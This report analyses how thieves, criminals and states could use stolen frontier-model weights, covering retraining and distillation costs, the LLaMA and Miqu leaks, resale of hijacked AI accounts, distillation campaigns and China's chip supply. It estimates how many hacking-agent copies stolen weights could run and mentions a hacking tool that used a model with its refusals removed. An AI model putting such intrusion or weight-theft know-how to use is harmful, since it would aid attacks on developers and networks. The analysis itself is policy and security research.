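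| Work on a model like K3 | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 5.3 million attempts | 1.1 million | $2.5 million | 44 days |
| Pre-training on one trillion more tokens | 170,000 | $0.4 million | 7 days |
| Pre-training on 20 trillion more tokens | 3.5 million | $8 million | 144 days |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. LMSYS's launch software was probably slow, which makes the first row too high, but the long agent tasks developers now use would take more compute per attempt than short mathematics answers.

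The cheap option in the table achieves very little. Leading models have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so another trillion adds only a few per cent to that, and only if the developer had not already used the same text. OpenAI's study hints that adding data on a single subject may also help little. gpt-oss had about half as much biology-related text in its pre-training as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests.

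LoRA is a poor fit for pre-training because the data contain far more than the added parameters can hold. Continuing to pre-train a stolen model therefore needs the full 45 terabytes of training memory, or a slower setup that moves some of it to disk. The stolen file would also lack the optimiser state, so the thief would have to rebuild it from zero, a nuisance that every fine-tuning project deals with. A file copied from the machines that serve customers might also be quantised, which would make it a worse starting point than the version the developer trains from.

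A large company or a government could pay for any run in the table. It would also have to pay for failed runs, such as one of DeepSeek's in 2025, and for smaller experiments to choose which large run to try. Developers' own runs may be much larger. xAI reportedly used as much computing on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. If the developer of a K3-sized model did the same after pre-training on 20 trillion tokens, its reinforcement learning would use about 4,500 times as much computing as LMSYS's run. A run that size would also need enough varied, reliably scored tasks to keep thousands of chips supplied, and a thief would have the results of the developer's last run but not its tasks.

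### How fast a stolen model ages

Open-weight models keep improving while a thief works on a stolen one. AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models did as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, a thief who stole a model on its release day and needed three months to reconstruct its design would have an advantage in hacking for one to four months before a free model matched it.

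That advantage could still be large while it lasted. In the joint British and American test, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, and the leading American models completed 28.5, according to the technology news site TechInformed. GLM-5.2, which the agencies called the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, completed 11. A thief who copied a leading American model in July would have gained 11.5 steps over K3, about twice K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

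*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight releases, warns against reading too much into such lags. The gap between release dates, the time a particular group needs to obtain a usable substitute, and the time until an actual attack are different quantities, and AISI measured only the first. A group with a working stolen model might keep using it long after a better one was free, because switching takes effort. A group without the chips to run K3 gains nothing from its release. The lag is also for hacking ability, and a stolen model's advantage in knowing obscure facts probably lasts longer.

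LoRA's added parameters work only with the weights they were trained with, so a thief who moved to a newer model would have to repeat the training, although the tasks and scoring programs could be reused. An intruder who kept access to the developer's systems could avoid most of this work by copying each new version as it appeared. The developer's researchers would then be improving the model for the thief, and a few engineers could do the remaining work.

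### Distilling a stolen model into a smaller one

Someone who cannot keep a server of B300s running could use the stolen model for a limited time to teach a smaller student model. A student with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good desktop graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model of this size that Meta distilled from its own much stronger Muse for people to run on their own machines.

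The teaching material is fairly cheap to generate. A million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each total ten billion tokens. Generating them on the sixteen chips of the two-trillion-parameter example, at full load, would take 58 days and cost about $67,000. The thief could then give up the chips.

A thief who holds the weights can also use a more precise training method than rival companies can through paid access. The student generates an answer, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Miles v0.1* notes that the two models must share a tokenizer, because the teacher scores the student's own tokens. A stolen model probably has its own tokenizer, so a thief who wanted to use a free small model as the student would have to adapt the method or use the less precise one of training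 the student on the teacher's text.

How much capability survives distillation into a smaller model depends on the kind of capability. By Li's figure of 16 points for every tenfold increase in size, a 30-billion-parameter student should score about 31 points below a model the size of K3 on obscure facts, however good the teaching. Reasoning seems to survive better, since small models have improved at it quickly. RadixArk's 35-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on mathematics after learning to give shorter answers through distillation, but its teacher was an improved copy of itself, not a larger model.

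Distillation can also fail on the skills a thief might want. As part of the hacking study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. They had at most 264 challenges, and a much larger set might have worked. A thief would need a large supply of hacking tasks for the teacher to solve and a way to check the solutions. A thief who mainly wanted the stolen model's knowledge of obscure technical subjects would have to keep running it at full size.

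## What happened when weights leaked, and how criminals obtain AI now

The engineers who ran and retrained K3 had its developer's permission. In 2023 and 2024, people without permission obtained two strong models, Meta's LLaMA and the Mistral model that circulated as Miqu, and were using them within days. Criminals, though, have mostly sought access to models that other people run.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

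Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in versions from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code to run the model but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had LLaMA working on 4 March. He had loaded the smallest version into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which one high-end gaming card could supply. He had doubts about its first answer.

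Later that month, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They held back the trained weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, noted the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy. Public accounts of who modified LLaMA, and how fast, therefore over-represent people who had no reason to hide their work.

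The model known as Miqu leaked through a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a quantised copy of the 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on two gaming cards. Within days someone had converted the copy to a larger format that worked with the usual fine-tuning tools, though the conversion could not restore the detail lost in quantisation.

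The Decoder summarised early tests by hobbyists, in which Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. His comment under the files only suggested that the poster credit the company.

These leaks are a poor guide to how many people could run a stolen frontier model. K3's file is about 45 times the size of Miqu's at four bits. Downloading it over a 100-megabit home connection would take about 35 hours, and running it would take a server with eight B300s. Software for the leaked models was also easy to get. Meta had published LLaMA's code, and free programs already supported Llama 2, Meta's next model, which Mistral had retrained to build Miqu. In both cases a developer had prepared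 the files for outsiders to run, which a closed laboratory has no reason to do. Nobody had to break in, either. Miqu's leaker worked for a company with a legitimate copy, and LLaMA's leaker presumably had one too.

People would probably share the work of running a leaked frontier model, as they did with earlier leaks. One person converted Miqu, and everyone else downloaded the result. If a closed model with trillions of parameters leaked publicly, a single skilled group could work out its design and publish the code, and anyone with enough chips could then run it. A thief who kept the weights private would have to do that work alone. But LLaMA and Miqu drew so much effort partly because few free models were as good. A model leaked today would have to be clearly better than K3 to attract the same interest.

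### Stolen accounts and resold access

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for using a model through someone else's account without permission. The intruder usually finds the access keys to a company's cloud account, checks which models the account can use, and sends requests that the company pays for. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Sysdig's researchers watched an attacker on 28 November 2025 start with keys left in publicly readable storage and take full control of an Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes. The attacker then sent requests to Claude, Llama and DeepSeek R1 on the victim's account.

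The best-known figures for what this costs victims are estimates. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible loss at over $46,000 a day for an account with Claude 2 and over $100,000 for one with Claude 3 Opus. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes the $46,000 as a worst case that Sysdig modelled. Actual losses can still be large. One victim lost $30,000 in three hours, according to Sysdig's annual threat report.

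Stolen keys often end up behind a proxy, a server that passes many users' requests through them. Information Security Buzz reported that one such proxy handled over two billion tokens in four and a half days, at an estimated cost of nearly $50,000, or about $11,000 a day. This estimate looks high. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 865.59 million of the tokens and $38,951.55 of the cost, which is $45 per million. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for that model and $75 per million output tokens, so the estimate seems to be based on the midpoint. Chat programs resend the whole conversation with every message, so most of the tokens were probably input. If nine-tenths were, the Opus bill would have been about $18,000.

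Most customers are not sophisticated. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined in 2024 were for role-play. One of the other users was a student at a Russian university, working on a final project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Sysdig concluded that some buyers live in countries under sanctions and that others have lost their own accounts, so they may be unable to buy access legally.

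By early 2026 the resale had become an organised business. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, observed through honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December and January. One part of the operation scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, and another tested each find within two to eight hours. A marketplace then sold access to more than 30 models through Discord and Telegram, as SecurityWeek reported. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, points out that a buyer in such a market needs no technical skill. If a criminal group got a stolen model running, there would already be a channel for selling access to it.

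### Modest open-weight models

Clark's report is the clearest account of someone using open-weight models for what looks like attack software. In June 2026 Sysdig found an unknown person in India whose automated hacking tool was sending requests to another organisation's model server. The owner had left the server open to the internet without a password, and researchers have counted about 175,000 servers similarly exposed. The tool sent requests for about 15 hours over two days. It requested four open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, the largest of which had its refusals removed. It also requested three commercial models that the server did not have, which suggests that its author had designed it for paid services and switched to a free one.

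The tool in this case may not have been built for crime. Every target was on a private practice network, and Clark says the tool's purpose could be legitimate, though using the server without permission was still illegal. The case still fits Puri's argument that small models are enough for many digital crimes, because the tool's developer evidently considered models of this size worth building a tool around. Clark does not report how well they performed.

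### Why criminals use models that others run

Criminals may avoid hosting large models themselves because it takes money, skill and a supplier who doesn't ask questions. They may also prefer models hosted by others because the best ones are better than anything they can download. Or they may never have had the chance to buy stolen weights. The effect of a theft would depend on the reason. If hosting is the obstacle, a stolen model would be of little use to most criminals. If they only lack the weights, a theft would help them immediately.

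DeepSeek's models offer a partial test, because anyone can download the weights and run the same model that DeepSeek sells. Sysdig found DeepSeek-V3 on a criminal proxy a few days after its release on 26 December 2024, and the attacker in November 2025 called R1 through the victim's account. Neither better quality nor a lack of weights can explain why these criminals used hosted copies, which leaves the cost and trouble of running the models themselves. The evidence is thin, though, because a proxy's operator can add another model at almost no cost, whether or not customers want it.

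The trouble of hosting a model may matter more to criminals than the cost. An ordinary laptop can run the smallest models that Clark's tool requested, yet its author used a stranger's server. Clark attributes this to the lack of any bill, usage limit or link to the user's identity. Cost also doesn't explain why a larger operation would not host its own model. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for K3, one server with eight B300s could have handled the two-billion-token proxy's traffic, and renting it for four and a half days would have cost roughly $4,000. That is far less than the list price of the stolen service, but the operators paid neither the rent nor the list price.

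There is also some evidence that quality keeps criminals on hosted models. People using stolen keys can choose a model without worrying about its price, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model, handled about two-fifths of the proxy's tokens. This evidence is weak, because the newer and cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by then overtaken Opus in ability. The release of K3 in July 2026 allows a better test, because K3 can be downloaded and is close to the best closed models on many tasks. If quality had kept criminals on hosted models, private K3 services should start to appear in underground markets, and stolen Claude keys should lose some of their value. If the obstacle is hosting a model themselves, criminals should keep stealing accounts, including accounts with companies that host K3. All the reports of criminal use above predate K3's release.

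A lack of stolen weights would become the best explanation only if criminals were found to be running models as large as K3 on machines they control, because the weights would then be the only thing they were missing. The Fireworks intruders may also provide a clue, since they reached both access keys and some model weights. If they sold the keys and ignored the weights, that would suggest they saw little use in hosting models, though only weakly, because the weights probably came from open models.

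None of the reports can rule out that some criminals already host large models. Sysdig and Pillar learn about attacks from cloud accounts and decoy servers, so they would not see a model running on privately rented chips. Better evidence would come from the customer records of companies that rent out chips, from computers that police seize, or from an underground service whose answers closely match those of a particular open-weight model.

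Stolen cloud accounts could supply the machines too. Sysdig's annual report describes attackers who used one to start more than 500 cryptocurrency-mining machines every 20 seconds. Some kinds of mining can run on ordinary cloud machines, but K3 needs scarce chips, and cloud companies are more careful about who gets them.

### Companies that distil American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers also relied on resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

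The details suggest capable technical staff. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to produce scores for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would be hard without largely automated data collection. OpenAI told Congress in February that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data generation with large-scale cleaning of that data and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

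Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for export controls. A rough calculation gives only limited support to the first claim. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion tokens. By the rule used earlier for pre-training, training a model of K3's size on all of them once would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or a little over a day on 1,000 chips. Pre-training the student model, further reinforcement learning and serving the result to customers take much more computing. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek do all three, which is much better evidence of their capacity than the distillation is.

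The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory that accused six firms. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated June 2026, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot probably collected the data and finished training K3 on it in less than two months.

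Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away.

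According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would add less than $40,000 to that figure, assuming 10,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens, the current price of Claude Opus output. DeepSeek's requests to other companies' models would add more. DeepSeek presumably saved mainly by not having to repeat research that those companies had already paid for.

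Other objections concern the accusers. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and normal industry practice begins, and Computer Weekly noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. These objections bear on whether distillation is wrong, but hardly on whether the companies have the chips and staff to use what they extract. The Chinese embassy did dispute the facts, calling the White House's version of the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Outsiders cannot check the account records that the accusations rest on.

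Each of the six companies trained a model it had built itself, so none had to reconstruct a closed model's design. The campaigns therefore don't show how quickly the companies could run stolen weights. Stolen weights would still be useful to them, because they could train their own models on a stolen model's outputs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that capabilities gained by distillation may not last as detection improves. Better detection would not stop a company that already had the weights.

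## Computing power that states and large companies could put behind a stolen model

The Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation already train and serve large models of their own, so they have the engineers needed to run and adapt a stolen one. It is harder to say whether they have the chips. Analysts count national chip stocks in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

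### China's stock of chips

In spring 2026 the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the AI chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented totaled 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. His central estimate is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold worldwide.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
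|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Press reports, indictments, simulation |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports of shipments |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres, simulation |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and Zakaria is unsure that its chips reach their advertised speeds.

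Counting in H100s probably understates how useful China's H20s are for running a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits on arithmetic speed, and Zakaria counts the 1.5 million or so that China bought as only 224,000 H100s. But he notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference because it reads from memory so quickly. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total would be about 4.1 million.

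Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute inside China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. For one of them, Epoch added up the nearly 300,000 chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the doubtful allegations, and scaled up the rest on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged chips, so this estimate depends heavily on how many of those chips reached China.

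Epoch's other estimate multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each one sells. This method came from the American think-tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Trade statistics also fit large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

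The figure for rented chips is little better than a guess. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies might rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from American cloud companies. Zakaria doubts that China can use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data so far, but this is a weak reason, since the chips in a training run exchange most of their data within the data centre. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Kratsios, the White House adviser, believes Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia Blackwell chips that it had either smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand. A thief who rented chips abroad would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines, often within reach of American law.

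Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published by ChinaTalk, checks Zakaria's total by estimating demand for chips. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running all the time. Allowing for idle time and adding a pool for training raised this to 558,000. He then assumed that only a fifth of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. The two men worked independently, but the match between their totals is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's depends on that assumed share. A tenth would give 5.6 million, and three-tenths 1.9 million. The 558,000 is firmer, and if Zakaria's count is about right, China has many chips that are idle, in transit or not yet set up.

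American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Zakaria counts inside China, and that Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025. Figures for individual Chinese companies are scarce, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the main public database, lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. A leaked figure for DeepSeek is discussed below.

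### Other states that might steal or buy weights

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for Russia, Iran or North Korea, and there is no firm public total for the Gulf states. The public information is mostly about export rules, which RAND researcher Lennart Heim described in a late 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Export controls on AI chips covered Russia as well as China, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed a licence, to which Washington could attach conditions. One proposal was to have American cloud companies run the chips in the Gulf and check who used them. A Gulf government that ran a stolen American model on those chips would be taking a considerable risk, although Heim points out that knowing who uses a chip does not reveal what they run on it.

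None of these states would need a large stock of chips to run one model. K3 fits on eight B300s or sixteen B200s. Epoch's report cites a vendor who told *The New York Times* that Chinese companies ordered 200 to 300 restricted chips at a time, and selling them is legal within China. If the chips were B200s, one order of 250 could run fifteen copies of K3, each able to serve several agents. Whether Chinese traders would sell such an order on to Moscow or Tehran is unknown. The lack of a national count therefore makes it hard to judge whether these states could serve a stolen model to millions of people, but matters little to whether they could run one.

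### Huawei's output and DeepSeek's shortage

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, spent four hours answering investors' questions online. A purported transcript later spread on the Chinese internet, and The Low Down published parts of it in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes.

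In the transcript, Liang estimates that training a frontier model would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* adds that this excludes the chips needed for research. Huawei could offer him only 16,000 chips. Transformer puts Huawei's expected output for the year at 750,000 chips, to be shared among all its Chinese customers. It quotes Liang as calling the shortage "basically unsolvable" for now. He expected it to last at least three years.

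Liang's order would have taken more than a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output, but he was offered about 2%. After DeepSeek released V4, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, a deliberately high assumption, they would equal about 4% of Nvidia's computing power that year. Huawei is expected to make 750,000.

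Some of his numbers are uncertain. A founder who is raising money to buy chips has a reason to stress how few he has. He also says that the largest current models activate about 800 billion parameters for each token, against about 10 billion in Chinese models. He gives no source for the first figure, and the second does not match DeepSeek's own V4 Pro, which activates 49 billion. His ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is also uncertain. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) cites a calculation in the Chinese press that training a two-trillion-parameter model takes 15,000 Nvidia B200s or 30,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, a ratio of two to one.

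Liang's shortage concerns training, where all the chips work on one job and the deadline determines how many he needs. If 200,000 chips could finish the run in three months, 16,000 would take about three years, and the model would be long out of date. Running a finished model doesn't require so many chips at once, because the operator can divide them into small sets that work independently. At Liang's ratio, the eight B300s that hold K3 correspond to 32 Huawei chips, so the 16,000 would make 500 sets, each able to run the model without the others.

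OKDIARIO reports that Huawei planned to release one version of the 950, for parts of the work of answering users, early in 2026 and the version for training only at the end of the year. A news report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, gives a production goal of about 100,000 for the training version, half of what Liang wanted for himself. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that he expected the first training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest. A company in his position would have chips for running a stolen model months before it had chips for training a successor.

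### What 16,000 chips could run

By Liang's ratio, the 16,000 chips equal about 4,000 GB300s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per GB300. They would fill two of Huawei's largest systems, which link over 8,000 chips each, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. The table estimates how many copies of a stolen model the chips could run under three sets of assumptions. All three assume that engineers have moved the model to Huawei's chips and got the software to run about as well as on Nvidia's.

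| How the model runs | Copies, at four Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | Copies, at two |
|---|---|---|
| One long agent session per Nvidia chip, as SemiAnalysis measured for K3 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 100 copies on 16 Nvidia chips, as in the two-trillion-parameter example | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| The same example, with 800 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion | 3,100 | 6,200 |

The first row is probably the best guide for agents, but 4,000 may be too low, because memory was the limit in SemiAnalysis' test and four Huawei chips together probably have more memory than one GB300. If Liang is right about 800 billion active parameters, though, a closed frontier model could take far more computing power to run than K3.

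### Heim's argument about deployment

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would catch up with American ones but argued that this would matter less than people feared. He thinks the American advantage is in total compute. American companies spend only a fraction of theirs on training frontier models and use the rest to serve more customers, try more research ideas and sell AI services abroad, which China cannot do on the same scale. After DeepSeek released R1, Just Security similarly argued that cheaper models make large amounts of compute more important because more people use them.

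In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim called stealing weights a "shortcut" because the thief doesn't need the tens of thousands of chips used in training. But he said the thief would still need chips to serve every user. A country short of chips might support one million users instead of ten million, and a competitor with ten times the compute would in effect have ten times as many AI agents working for it. How much a chip shortage limits a thief depends on what the thief uses the model for.

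A hacking unit limited to 4,000 copies would run out of worthwhile targets, and of people to use what it stole, well before it ran out of chips. About 1,200 agents were on the message board in the Hugging Face attack, so 4,000 copies would be enough for three such operations at once. Each would take about 4,800 Huawei chips, or 0.6% of the year's output. At 20 tokens of output a second, a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network takes about 14 hours, so 4,000 copies could make nearly 7,000 attempts a day. If three in ten succeeded, as with Claude Mythos Preview, the unit would complete about 2,000 intrusions a day into networks with no active defenders.

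A national research programme would run short of chips sooner. 4,000 copies could write a lot of code, but AI research also needs experiments, and chips running the copies can't run those experiments at the same time. According to the transcript, DeepSeek has about 20,000 H-series equivalents, so the Huawei chips would increase that by about half. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Based on the transcript's figure, that is roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, or sixteen times the Huawei allocation. Chips would be less of a constraint in fields such as chemistry or engineering, where the experiments take place in a laboratory or on ordinary computers.

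Heim's argument is strongest for the public chatbot. Corvino assumes that one H100-equivalent produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour and that chips used for Chinese inference are busy 55% of the time. At those rates, the 16,000 chips would produce about 106 billion tokens a day, enough for 106 million casual users at 1,000 tokens each. (Corvino estimates that 300 million such users would need only 1,000 H100-equivalents, but his own conversion rate gives more than 15,000, so he presumably had much smaller models in mind.) The same chips could serve only 3.5 million people who each ask a reasoning model five hard questions a day, at 6,000 tokens a question. Corvino estimates that China has 175 to 240 million regular users.

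The Chinese government could order more chips moved to the service. A tenth of Zakaria's total, 280,000 H100-equivalents, would serve nearly 100 million of those heavier users. But the chips would have to come from other uses, and the stolen model would compete with free Chinese ones. A ministry that wanted to give the whole population access to AI would probably choose V4 Pro, which costs about a tenth as much per token as K3, and keep a larger stolen model for work where the extra ability justified the chips. Heim's point therefore holds for wide deployment, where a stolen model would also add the least.

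### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a state using stolen weights is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a footnoted, month-by-month forecast in which an American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, a model that OpenBrain has kept to itself because it triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. An AI agent monitoring network traffic detects the transfer too late to stop it. DeepCent then hurries to use Agent-2 for AI research, as in the national research programme described above but with far more chips.

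The scenario's figure for China's chips was reasonable. It puts three million H100-equivalents inside China by mid-2026, about 12% of the world's total, while Zakaria's count for a few months earlier comes to 1.8 million, excluding rented chips. The scenario probably overestimated Huawei's output. It assumes that two million of Huawei's older 910C chips, equivalent to 800,000 H100s, were added in the year to mid-2026. Huawei is expected to make 750,000 newer chips in 2026, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at Liang's ratio.

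A larger difference is how concentrated China's computing power is. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026 and sends over 80% of new chips to one site, which has two million H100-equivalents by the time of the theft, half of what OpenBrain has. In reality, Huawei's customers were competing for chips in 2026, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 1% of the computing power the scenario gives DeepCent. The state has since moved closer to DeepSeek, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the company's new investors. The government could still commandeer chips after a theft, but scattered clusters with different makes of chip are much harder to use for one large training run than for running many separate copies of a model.

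The scenario's arithmetic for copies agrees fairly well with the example above. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, on 6% of its compute. If it has about four million H100-equivalents, each copy gets 1.2, compared with 2.5 for an agent on K3. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that all this labour, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster, speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research limit the pace. If so, a thief with a tenth as many copies would lose much less than nine-tenths of the benefit. This makes Heim's point that ten times the compute means ten times the workforce less important, at least if the workforce is what counts, but the thief would still be short of chips for experiments.

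In the scenario, DeepCent also solves its software problems quickly. Its chips are of mixed makes and poorly connected, but with Agent-2's help it gets close to American efficiency within about a month. Tuning V4's software took about as long, even with a published design and help from the chip makers. DeepCent's spies inside OpenBrain could presumably supply the design. Without them, a month looks optimistic, since the stolen model cannot help until it runs.

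#### Why there is no second theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates a company's security by the strongest of RAND's five classes of attacker that it could keep from its weights for two months with 95% confidence. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level two at the end of 2024, enough to stop individual professional hackers, partly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees could access the weights. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches level three in 2026, which should hold against a criminal group with about ten experienced people and a million dollars. China's attack succeeds because it has the resources of a leading state, which RAND's top class puts at about 1,000 people and a billion dollars.

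In the scenario, the American government takes over much of the defence after the theft. Soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres and adds a layer of encryption to the rest. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and copying it out at the new speeds would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies expect to notice preparations for such a long operation. Dean thinks that full protection against a top-priority state attack would take about a year to reach from level three, even with government help and AI security staff, but events move so fast that China has few chances before then.

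The most serious objection is that the speed limit works only if the thief needs the whole file. A developer's rivals may be able to capture much of what a model gained from reinforcement learning in a far smaller form and add it to a model they already have, as DeepCent already has Agent-2. Models may also get smaller, as Musk's figures for Grok 4.5 suggest, and quantisation shrinks any file further. Each of these would make a second theft, which would otherwise take months, shorter and much harder to notice.

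Dean thinks American companies protect their research secrets much less well than their model weights, because a month's most valuable insights might fit in a kilobyte and employees can carry them in their heads. He says this is about a million times less data than the weights, but his own figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes give a ratio of two billion. Even without stealing a second model, DeepCent could keep improving Agent-2 with OpenBrain's latest methods.

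In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 is the best model for only about a month. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, and DeepCent has to close the gap with the older model and half as many chips. Real Chinese companies may start from a stronger position. DeepCent is about six months behind when it steals Agent-2, while K3 came close to the best closed models on some tests within weeks of their release. Moonshot or DeepSeek would gain less from a stolen model than DeepCent does, but their engineers already run models with trillions of parameters and would probably need less time to start using it.

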